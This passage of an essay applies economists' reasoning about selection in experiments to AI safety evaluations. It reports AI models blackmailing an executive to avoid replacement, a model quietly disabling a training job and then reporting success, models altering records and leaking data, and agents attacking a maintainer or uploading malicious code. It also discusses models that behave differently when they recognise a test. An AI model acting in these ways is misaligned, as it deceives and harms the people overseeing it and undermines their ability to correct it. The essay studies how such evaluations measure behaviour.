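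Laboratory and field results seem to agree better on the effects of treatments, the changes that an experimenter introduces. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) reanalyzed social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in both settings. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimated effects was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Coppock and Green warn that researchers chose the comparisons case by case and may have published the successful ones more often.

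Behavior inside and outside the laboratory agrees much less for individuals. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether a person's behavior in the standard games predicts how that person treats others outside the laboratory. Participants came to a London laboratory on three days in one week, for £30 plus possible earnings. On the first day, they filled in a 20-item questionnaire about how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, including versions of the dictator game and a game about contributing to a common fund. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and as they left they met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody.

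None of the field behaviors or reports of past behavior was significantly related to what people did in the games. The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. About 40% of the correlations between games and field behavior in those studies were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that behavior in the games accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's field behavior.

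This is weaker evidence against the games than it looks, because a single act is a poor measure of a person's character in the field too. If a dictator's gift and an offer of help to a stranger each had a correlation of 0.4 with the same underlying generosity, and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be only 0.16. A low correlation doesn't show that the average in the games is wrong, but it does show that a person's behavior in one assigned situation is a poor predictor of their behavior in another. As Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez point out, the average correlation in published studies may even be too high, since journals prefer positive results.

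### Who volunteers for experiments

If volunteers were much more generous than other people, that alone could explain why laboratories find so much giving. Armin Falk, Stephan Meier and Christian Zehnder tested this in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (2013), using the University of Zurich's records of donations that students made to its social funds before any experimenter had recruited them. Students who gave to the funds were no more likely than others to take part in experiments. In a separate trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, students and residents of Zurich behaved much alike. If anything, the residents returned more, so student samples would understate this form of generosity.

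Blair Cleave, Nikos Nikiforakis and Robert Slonim used a different design in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?* (2013). They had 1,173 students play a trust game and choose between lotteries during class, and separately invited all of them to a laboratory experiment. Because they had measured nearly all the students beforehand, they could compare volunteers directly with people who stayed away, which an ordinary experiment cannot do. The students who came to the laboratory did not differ significantly from the others in trust, trustworthiness or attitude to risk.

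Volunteers do differ in other ways. Slonim and other colleagues gave 892 economics students some experiments and a survey in their tutorials, which 96% completed, and then advertised a laboratory session to them. Those who came had less money to spend, worked fewer hours, were more interested in economics and did volunteer work more often. In the researchers' model, such differences could combine to overrepresent some types of student by more than two to one. Relying on volunteers would therefore be a problem for a study of how people trade time for money, though it might not be for a study of trust.

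The direct tests do not rule out a bias in generosity, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Levitt and List report that the dealers who declined List's laboratory invitation were less generous at the card show than those who accepted, but the samples were too small for a firm conclusion. They also cite a comparison by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman in which volunteers instead gave less than students who took part during class. There is therefore no consistent evidence that volunteering produces a large bias in generosity.

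None of this addresses whether people would have chosen to be in a dictator game. In the Pittsburgh experiment by Lazear and colleagues, the same volunteers gave far less once they could leave, so differences between volunteers and other people cannot explain the drop.

### Households that knew a fundraiser was coming

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier studied the question in a door-to-door fundraising experiment, reported in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). In 2008 they sent fundraisers to about 7,700 households in suburbs of Chicago. Some households got no warning, some got a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer with a "do not disturb" box they could check to prevent the visit. The households did not know they were in a study, so nobody could volunteer for it or decline.

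The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%, depending on the charity and the type of flyer, although people who enjoy giving would, if anything, try to be at home for the visit. The flyer with the box also reduced giving by 28 to 42%, and the drop was concentrated among donations of less than $10.

As in the laboratory, the people who remained were not a representative sample. Households that would have given a few dollars to make a fundraiser leave checked the box or did not answer the door, while larger donations changed little. The average donation among those who still gave was therefore higher than it would have been if nobody could avoid the visit.

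DellaVigna and his co-authors modeled the household's decision and estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person costs people $3.80 for a children's hospital in the state and $1.40 for a charity elsewhere. They concluded that the campaigns left the average potential donor worse off. These estimates depend on the model, but the drop in giving was measured directly through random assignment. The objection raised against the laboratory exits also applies to interpretations of this drop, because a printed box may suggest to people that refusing is acceptable.

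### Shoppers who took another door

*Avoiding the Ask* (2017), by James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman, reports a field experiment that studied avoidance without telling people they could refuse. The researchers worked with the Salvation Army, a charity whose collectors ring bells outside American shops before Christmas. At a supermarket near Boston with two main doors, the collectors sometimes stood at only one, so shoppers could easily use the other, and sometimes stood at both. They either just rang the bell or also looked at shoppers and said "please give". The researchers recorded more than 17,000 passages through the doors.

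The spoken request sharply increased giving, but it also led some shoppers to avoid the collector. When the collector stood at one door and spoke, roughly a third of the shoppers who would otherwise have passed used another exit. A silent collector caused little avoidance. Giving was higher when collectors covered both doors, which is consistent with some of the avoiders being willing to give if asked.

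The treatment changed both who faced the request and how they responded. Counting donations per shopper asked would overstate how much speaking adds per shopper who visits the store, because it leaves out those who used the other door to avoid the request. The researchers could measure this avoidance only because they watched both doors and varied which ones had a collector. In this store, the gain from asking was larger than the loss from avoidance, so asking still raised donations overall, unlike in the invented case where half of the people walked away.

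Andreoni and his co-authors suggest that people avoid a direct request because they know it will move them. On this account, the shoppers who take the other door may include sympathetic people who expect to give in, as well as indifferent people who would have walked past anyway. Knowing that someone avoided a request therefore does not tell us what they would have done on hearing it.

An attractive offer can also change who takes part. In *Selection in a Field Experiment with Voluntary Participation* (2012), Pieter Gautier and Bas van der Klaauw studied hotel guests who could pay whatever they wanted for their stay. Guests who knew about the offer before they booked paid significantly less than those who did not. Advertising the offer seems to have attracted people who wanted a cheap room, much as Lazear and colleagues' one-dollar subsidy brought back the dictators who gave least. Some guests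 may also have felt freer to pay little after planning their trip around the offer.

### Dishonesty and government jobs

Two studies of public employment used similar measures of dishonesty and found selection in opposite directions. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked 669 university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. The researchers could not tell whether any particular report was false, but they knew how likely each total was if a student reported honestly. More than a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time.

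Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to say they wanted a government job. To check that the task measured something relevant to such jobs, Hanna and Wang gave it to government nurses. Those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. The task matched behavior at work better than the sharing games usually do. However, the task and the absences both involve dishonesty for personal gain, whereas Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared games about money with helping strangers.

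Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon, Frederik Hjorth and Asmus Leth Olsen ran a comparable study in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), more than 800 students at the University of Copenhagen played a dice game in which they could cheat undetected. There, the more honest students preferred public service. Dishonest students cared more about money and leaned toward better-paid jobs in private firms. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

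The Danish result makes it hard to generalize the Indian one to other governments. Dishonest people who want money may choose government jobs where officials can get away with taking bribes and unearned leave, and better-paid private jobs where officials can't. A test assigned to all students would therefore overstate dishonesty among future Danish officials and understate it among future Indian ones.

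Neither study followed the students into their careers. Both measured the students' stated job preferences, but who ends up in a job also depends on whom employers hire. Hanna and Wang found that screening applicants by ability would not have changed the average level of dishonesty, though other forms of screening might. The two samples also differ in many ways besides the level of corruption, so the comparison shows that the direction of selection can change, but not why.

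### What the dispute settled and left open

List, who had helped start the dispute, defended laboratory experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026). He notes that their share of papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000, and argues that this leaves a gap field experiments cannot fill. A laboratory can enforce the conditions for identifying a cause, while a natural field experiment, in which people go about their lives unaware of any study, measures an effect in the market where it matters. List urges economists to treat the two kinds of results as estimates of different quantities rather than competing measurements of the same one. Falk and Heckman had also called the methods complements, so the two sides now agree on this point.

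Other work that List cites suggests that studies often disagree more because of how they are designed and analyzed than because of who takes part. Christoph Huber and colleagues had many research teams design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, and randomly assigned thousands of people to the designs. Results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues drew on 86 studies of research methods and found that differences in design and analysis mattered more than differences in population. Accounting for these differences roughly doubled the margins of error. This fits the findings that student volunteers resemble other students in trust and attitude to risk, and that a small design change, such as letting people opt out, can cut giving by half.

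Economists have made less progress in predicting selection into situations. Levitt and List's formula covers how people choose an action within a situation but has no term for the choice to enter it. In Falk and Heckman's formula, entry is one of many unnamed causes. A natural field experiment does not need volunteers, but its subjects have already been selected into the market it studies. Its results are suitable for forecasting behavior in the same market, but they do not show what the people who stayed away would have done unless the experiment leaves some households unwarned or puts a collector at every door. A prediction for a third country's civil service would require knowing what its jobs offer to honest and dishonest applicants, and what the alternatives pay.

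## AI tests that force the situation

The best-known tests of misbehavior in AI models resemble the compulsory dictator game, in which nobody could avoid being asked to share. Some tests leave a model only two options, doing harm or failing at its goal. Others start the model partway through a task in which misbehavior has already begun. Both kinds let researchers study behavior that might otherwise be too rare to observe. They measure how often models misbehave once they are in the situation, but not how often the situation arises.

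### A scenario with one way to succeed

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for models that choose harmful actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. The main experiment cast each model as Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Alex's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, made serving American interests its primary goal. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that day with a model that shared it. Alex also learned from other emails that Johnson was having an affair.

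The researchers then closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that employees had already tried to change Johnson's mind and failed, so arguing with him looked pointless. The chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, so nobody could overrule him in time. The people next in line for his job shared his views, so getting him fired would not help. Alex could still do nothing and accept being replaced, but blackmail appeared to be the only way to protect its goal.

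Anthropic ran 16 models through this scenario 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. A few models had much lower rates, such as GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

Anthropic presented models with a binary dilemma for two reasons. With no easy way out, any misbehavior would fall into one category that was simple to count, and counting one behavior would allow comparisons between models. The researchers acknowledged that real deployments usually offer more options, so a model is more likely to find a harmless one. They also noted that their prompts put the important facts next to each other, which may have encouraged models to use the affair simply because it was there. They knew of no case of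 agentic misalignment in real use, in Anthropic's models or any others.

The researchers also kept rewriting their prompts to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. The 96% rate for Opus 4 therefore comes from a scenario they chose because it produced a high rate. They did not tune the prompts to other companies' models, so the high rates for those models are better evidence that the tendency was widespread.

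### How much the rates depend on the details

Anthropic varied the scenario to find out what caused the behavior. In one version the threat of replacement remained, but the new model had the same goals as the old one. In another experiment, on corporate espionage, the model's goal conflicted with the company's, but nobody threatened to replace the model. It received a message, supposedly from a rival firm, asking for confidential blueprints. The table shows some of the results.

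| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from one run of Llama 4 Maverick. The models therefore misbehaved in response to the pressure in the scenario.

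The details changed the rates so much that no single figure describes a model. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when its replacement had different goals and in none when the goals were the same, so a forecast for "models facing replacement" would depend almost entirely on how often each version occurs. The models also ranked differently on different behaviors. Sonnet 3.7 was far more likely than Qwen3-235B to blackmail but far less likely to leak.

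Even a question about the setting made a large difference. In another version, Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Of 500 runs, 21.4% contained the answer "real", and Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of those. Another 64.8% contained the answer "evaluation", with blackmail in 6.5% of them, and the rest gave no clear answer. Even if all the unclear runs had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the rates in the table.

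This result suggests that tests may understate misbehavior in real settings, but the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion about whether the danger was real. The model may be more likely to conclude that it is real in runs already heading toward blackmail, just as an agent already inclined to hide a mistake may be more likely to open the folder with the log. The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% may therefore partly reflect prior differences between the runs in the two groups. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions.

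### The charge of contrivance

Critics objected that the scenario was too contrived to reveal much about AI models. They said it would be extraordinary for one inbox at a real company to contain so many convenient facts, and that a language model trained on stories might just be writing the ending the setup called for. Some questioned whether the behavior was even wrong. They argued that many sane people would also choose blackmail if an experimenter had removed every other option, and compared the test to putting a model in a trolley problem and then accusing it of murder. Critics also complained that the study did not identify the real situation the scenario was meant to represent.

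Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepted that the settings were unrealistic but defended the study because its purpose was to prove that such situations exist. It documented a failure mode in which models do serious harm without being instructed to, because the context seems to imply that a harmful action comes next. Safety training should have prevented this but had not. Hubinger granted that the models were probably continuing what looked like fiction. But developers do not want a model to blackmail people whenever a situation looks fictional to it, and nobody can be sure that ordinary work will never look that way.

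Hubinger responded to the moral objection by pointing to the version without a goal conflict, in which a model that used blackmail gained only its own survival. He thinks AI models should almost never act to preserve themselves, even though people may. He described the research as a search for the most realistic setting in which models still misbehave, alternating between fictional scenarios that produce misbehavior and realistic ones that do not.

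Hubinger's defense works for the claim that blackmail can occur, which needs only a few clear cases, so it hardly matters whether the rate was 96% or 20%. The defense does not support a claim about how common blackmail is, and Hubinger did not make one. The complaint about the missing real situation is harder to answer when the goal is a forecast, because nobody can estimate how often a situation arises without knowing what counts as an instance of it.

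One critic tried to write a more plausible version, in which a company switches one feature of its product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model and the employees behave more professionally. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half. In others it told employees about the affair or invented technical reasons why the switch was unsafe. The critic then deleted an instruction from one version that told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Opus 4 did not try to preserve itself in any of the ten runs without that instruction. The original scenario still produced blackmail after the same deletion.

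These trials were quick and informal, but they suggest that the closed scenario pressured the model to resist and steered that resistance toward blackmail, as Anthropic had intended. A forecast of blackmail based on the original test would have been far too high for the critic's version, though a forecast of resistance in general would have been closer.

The effect of closing the alternatives can be written as a formula. Among all the conflicts between a model's goal and its employer's plans, let x be the share in which every legitimate route is closed. Then:

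blackmail rate = x × (rate when routes are closed) + (1 − x) × (rate when a route is open)

As an invented example, suppose that every legitimate route is closed in 1% of conflicts, and that the model blackmails someone in 96% of those conflicts and in 2% of the rest. The overall blackmail rate is then 0.96% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and two-thirds of the blackmail happens in conflicts where the model had a legitimate alternative. A test that closes every route can therefore measure the rate in those conflicts perfectly and still miss most of the blackmail. When a later study restored a legitimate route, harmful actions fell steeply.

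### Newer models on old and new scenarios

Later Claude models score close to zero on the blackmail scenario, but the low scores are hard to interpret. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic changed its training. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare models to work as agents.

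One remedy is to train models on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. In one experiment, they trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do harm in a similar dilemma. The model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Among the models Anthropic has released, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

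Models also recognize the test. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the safety report for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to publish full results for these scenarios because the model had often said it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a real emergency. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, after which its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

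Researchers outside Anthropic have also found little misbehavior in the old scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a method for improving ethical reasoning, replicates the blackmail and espionage tests. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, models either refused or reached the length limit partway through what read like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

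In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a model works as a research agent at an AI company, on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this will stop the model from saying it withdraws its consent. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post, and the training run will start that night. This scenario is less closed than the one with Alex, because the agent can still openly refuse to help.

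In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training job would load a certain file without checking it. It put in a file of zeros, so the job ran normally but removed nothing, and then reported a successful run. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once. The ten other models never did, although many openly blocked or changed the job.

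In a second scenario, a founder asked the model to clean up company records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. In a third, a model found evidence that its company was misreporting a safety result. Models rarely leaked information outside the company. Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, with 3 leaks in 20 runs.

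Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the search for each scenario focused on particular models, so a low rate may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that works best on that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more often than any other model. It hid its interference at a similar rate whether or not it said this, but with so few runs this is weak evidence.

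The 2025 statement that nobody knew of a real case is now out of date. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun that proposed a code change to the software library matplotlib. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Nobody had removed the agent's other options, such as revising the code or dropping the matter.

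Anthropic has also investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, and the one that worried it most was Claude Mythos 5 going to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Across the incidents, Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In the 2025 experiment, Opus 4 misbehaved less when it said it was in a test, so a test that models recognize as artificial could understate how often they misbehave. But if models sometimes do harm because they don't realize the consequences are real, such a test could also overstate it.

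eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, a more recent model. The figure for an earlier Mythos model was roughly 80%. So models that rarely or never blackmail in the 2025 scenario can still misbehave at high rates in others.

### Starting the model partway through

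The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the other way of forcing a situation. In April 2026 it published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. The institute tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company: pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, plus Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

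The study had two parts. In the unprompted test, each model had to carry out a whole research task without human help and had opportunities to sabotage it. According to UK AISI, the 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the results could threaten the model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models. The graders had flagged a few runs, but the reviewers judged these to be grading errors.

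A model could also avoid sabotage by refusing the task, as earlier models often had. A low sabotage rate would then partly reflect runs in which the model never had a chance to sabotage anything. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so refusals cannot explain their clean results. However, Kirk and colleagues note that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

In the other part, a continuation test, a separate model produced realistic sequences of reasoning and actions in which an agent had begun to sabotage the research. The researchers cut these sequences at various points and gave the earlier portion to the model under test as its own task history. They checked whether it pointed out and corrected the problem or continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

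Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the task history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview's output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why the rates differ.

Evaluation awareness makes both parts harder to interpret. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data, and Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was especially likely to mention without being asked that it might be in a test. Its 0% may therefore reflect caution about being observed. Prefill awareness, Kirk and colleagues' term for a model's ability to notice that somebody else wrote the earlier steps, is a less likely explanation for the low rates because the models rarely showed it.

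### From a continuation rate to a forecast

It would be a mistake to read the 7% as the chance that Mythos Preview sabotages a research task. The figure applies only after sabotage has begun. Let h be the chance that a task reaches such a point, and let c be the chance that the model carries on from there. Then:

rate of continued sabotage = h × c

At a continuation rate of 7%, there would be 700 cases of continued sabotage per million tasks if one task in 100 reached that point, but only 7 if one in 10,000 did. The continuation test measures the continuation rate, c, but not the share of tasks that reach that point, h, because the researchers wrote the beginning themselves.

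As with OpenAI's test of agents at barriers, the rates also do not show which model would have the most cases in practice. Sonnet 4.6 would have more cases than Mythos Preview if it reached the starting point more than 1.75 times as often. The unprompted test found no sabotage by either model, so it cannot show whether Sonnet 4.6 reaches the starting point that much more often.

Multiplying h by the measured c also assumes that runs that reach the starting point on their own resemble the runs the researchers placed there. Suppose that in one run out of 200, Mythos Preview would start sabotaging the research on its own and would always continue any sabotage already begun. In the other runs, it would never start but would continue sabotage begun by someone else 6.5% of the time. A continuation test would give a c of about 7%. But the correct c for sabotage the model started would be 100%, because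 only the first kind of run would start sabotage and all of those runs would continue it.

The measured rate is better suited to predicting how a model handles sabotage it inherits. In that case another model started the sabotage, so the receiving model's own inclinations did not determine whether it reached that point. UK AISI says it ran the test partly because, in a research environment with several models, one may take over a trajectory that another produced and should notice and correct what went wrong. To forecast how often a model would fail to do so, a company would also need to know how often its agents hand over sabotaged work and whether that work resembles the test material. It could not simply apply the rate to text the model wrote itself, because models may treat other authors' work differently. Exit rates were higher in transcripts written by other models, which suggests that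 they do.

UK AISI also suggests that a model willing to continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations that the unprompted test did not cover, though it says this relationship remains unclear. If the relationship holds, the continuation rate would be a warning sign even for a company that never passes work from one model to another. The institute therefore treats the continuation test as useful but less direct evidence than the unprompted test.

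### What zero cases can rule out

The unprompted result of zero does not mean that the rate of sabotage is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken to be the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With one run in each of the 297 scenarios, the upper limit for each model is 3/297, or about 1%. A model with a 1% sabotage rate would sabotage 10,000 of a million research tasks, yet a test of this size would find no cases about one time in 20. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the institute would need about 30,000 runs with no sabotage.

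If Mythos Preview begins sabotage in at most 1% of tasks and has a continuation rate of 7%, it continues its own sabotage in at most 700 tasks per million. If it always continued, the limit would be 10,000 per million. The true figure could be zero in both cases.

The calculation makes favorable assumptions. It treats the scenarios as independent, although many are variations on the same features. If the 297 scenarios provided only as much information as 50 unrelated ones, the limit would be 6% instead of 1%. It also assumes that the graders catch all sabotage. If they caught 80% of it, the 1% limit would rise to about 1.3%. Repeating each scenario several times would increase n, but it would not show how the model behaves in scenarios outside the set.

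Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. In another set of runs, reported by eWeek, UK AISI gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and made up false identities to win a maintainer's approval. A person rejected the code, and the institute said that the setup did not reflect commercial use. The April study did not include Mythos 5, so the results do not conflict, but they show that a clean record in one setting is weak evidence of how agents will behave in another. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's testing before release, so nobody can assume that the April results extend to it.

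The same rule applies to Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario. None of the ten models hid any interference in its 20 runs, so the upper limit on any one model's rate is about 14%. The shortcut 3/n gives 15% because it is slightly too high when n is small. Pooling the 200 runs would give a limit of 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten models.

### Answers to described situations

An easier method is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. They criticize tests that give a model a short description, often with a fixed list of answers, and are used to draw broad conclusions about its safety. The battery by Romero and colleagues has this format, with three possible answers to every question.

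According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, these tests rely on two assumptions. The first, situation-generalization, is that behavior in some situations carries over to the other situations that matter. The second, scaffold-generalization, is that a model's answers carry over to its behavior inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it information, carrying out its commands and storing its memory. They focus on scaffold-generalization, which they consider more neglected.

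An agent at work differs from a model answering a question in four ways. It receives a long stream of messages and files instead of a short summary. It composes a sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list. It sees the results of each action and adapts over many steps. Its scaffold also changes how it processes information, for instance by prompting it to plan or by giving it access to records of earlier work. A result from testing the model on questions would apply to the agent only if it held despite all four differences.

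Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Models also change their answers when somebody rewords a question without changing its meaning, so at least some of those answers must be wrong predictions of what the model would do.

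Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence about ability. For example, one scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a scaffold can change what a model does, but not that it makes the model more or less honest. They accept that their case is preliminary and that nobody has settled how well answers predict the behavior of agents.

Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Its chat-based safety training did not stop Claude Opus 4 from blackmailing people in agentic tests, the kind of failure Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would expect. But Kutasov and colleagues later trained a model on chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The chats involved no tools or actions, yet training on them reduced misbehavior in the agentic tests about as much as training on a far larger set of scenarios resembling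 those tests. What a model learns to say in conversation can therefore affect what it does as an agent, but this does not show that its answers predict how often it will misbehave.

The blackmail study falls between a questionnaire and a full deployment. Anthropic first ran a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer and found the messages by clicking through an email program. That was too slow to repeat hundreds of times with many models, so the published rates come from text prompts that contained the emails. The models wrote their own responses instead of picking from a list, but they did not have to search for the evidence.

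Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine a questionnaire in which a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. The corresponding agent sees a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It isn't told that the update will replace it or that it could make a copy. An agent that doesn't make the connection won't face the decision, so even truthful answers to the questionnaire would show only how often the model would copy itself once it faced that decision. Running the agent in the full workspace would also show how often it reaches the decision.

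## AI experiments in which the model can leave or choose

A model placed in a scenario where every option is harmful might have avoided that scenario if it could. Since 2025, researchers have started giving models a way to leave a conversation or a choice of what to work on. These experiments resemble the dictator games with an exit, and as with those games, it is unclear how far choices made for an experimenter carry over to ordinary use.

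### Three ways to leave a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, measured how often language models leave a conversation when they can. They tested three ways to leave. In the first, the model could call a tool to switch to a new conversation. In the second, it could write SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time. In the third, the researchers inserted a "well-being check" after the model's reply and asked it for one symbol to continue or another to leave. They removed the check and the model's answer before the conversation continued.

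The exit question requires the model to choose every time. With the tool or the code word, the model gets no reminder of the option and may lose track of it in a long conversation. All three versions included a statement that the model's choice would not affect the current conversation. Despite this, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sometimes called the tool 5 to 15 times in a row, with no effect, before answering the user.

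The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who shared them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their ChatGPT conversations. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B) answered every user message, with the real conversation up to that point as context. Ensign and colleagues counted the share of conversations in which a model left at least once, because a real exit would have ended the conversation there. The share ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the kind of exit and the dataset.

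Counting whole conversations makes the leaving rate depend on their length. A model with a 1% chance of leaving after each message would leave about 10% of ten-message conversations. The rate also depends on who the users were. When Ensign and colleagues looked for material for a further test, they set aside 3,614 conversations with sexual content and 728 on a single strange topic, probably all from one person.

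BailBench, a further test, has 1,630 single messages in 163 categories. Many are harmful requests, but others reflect less obvious situations in which Qwen2.5-7B had left real conversations, such as when a user corrected its mistake, raised a disgusting topic or claimed to be the assistant. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These figures do not estimate how often models would exit in everyday use, because Ensign and colleagues chose the messages to cover many kinds of exit, however rare, and 1,460 of the messages concern harm.

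### Correcting the exit rate

Ensign and colleagues believe their rates from real conversations are too high, partly because models sometimes chose the exit symbol by mistake. If a user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the exit question as the next text to translate. If a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to include the document, the model would ask for it and then mistake the exit question for the document. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B opted to leave a WildChat conversation, 1,852, or 22%, were errors of these kinds. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only 3 of the errors, or 166 if it reasoned first.

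The other reason is that a different model had written the earlier replies in each transcript. To measure this effect, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 answer the BailBench messages, then asked another model the exit question as though it had written the answers itself. Models left more often after these answers than after their own, in some cases about four times as often.

Ensign and colleagues have no good explanation for the increase. GPT-4 mostly gave the same one-sentence refusal, which seems to prompt exits, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were varied and had a similar effect. Imitation does not seem to explain it either, because both models left much less often themselves.

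Removing 22% of the exits and dividing the rest by four reduces the range from 0.28–32% to about 0.05–6%. Ensign and colleagues estimate the real rate at 0.06–7%.

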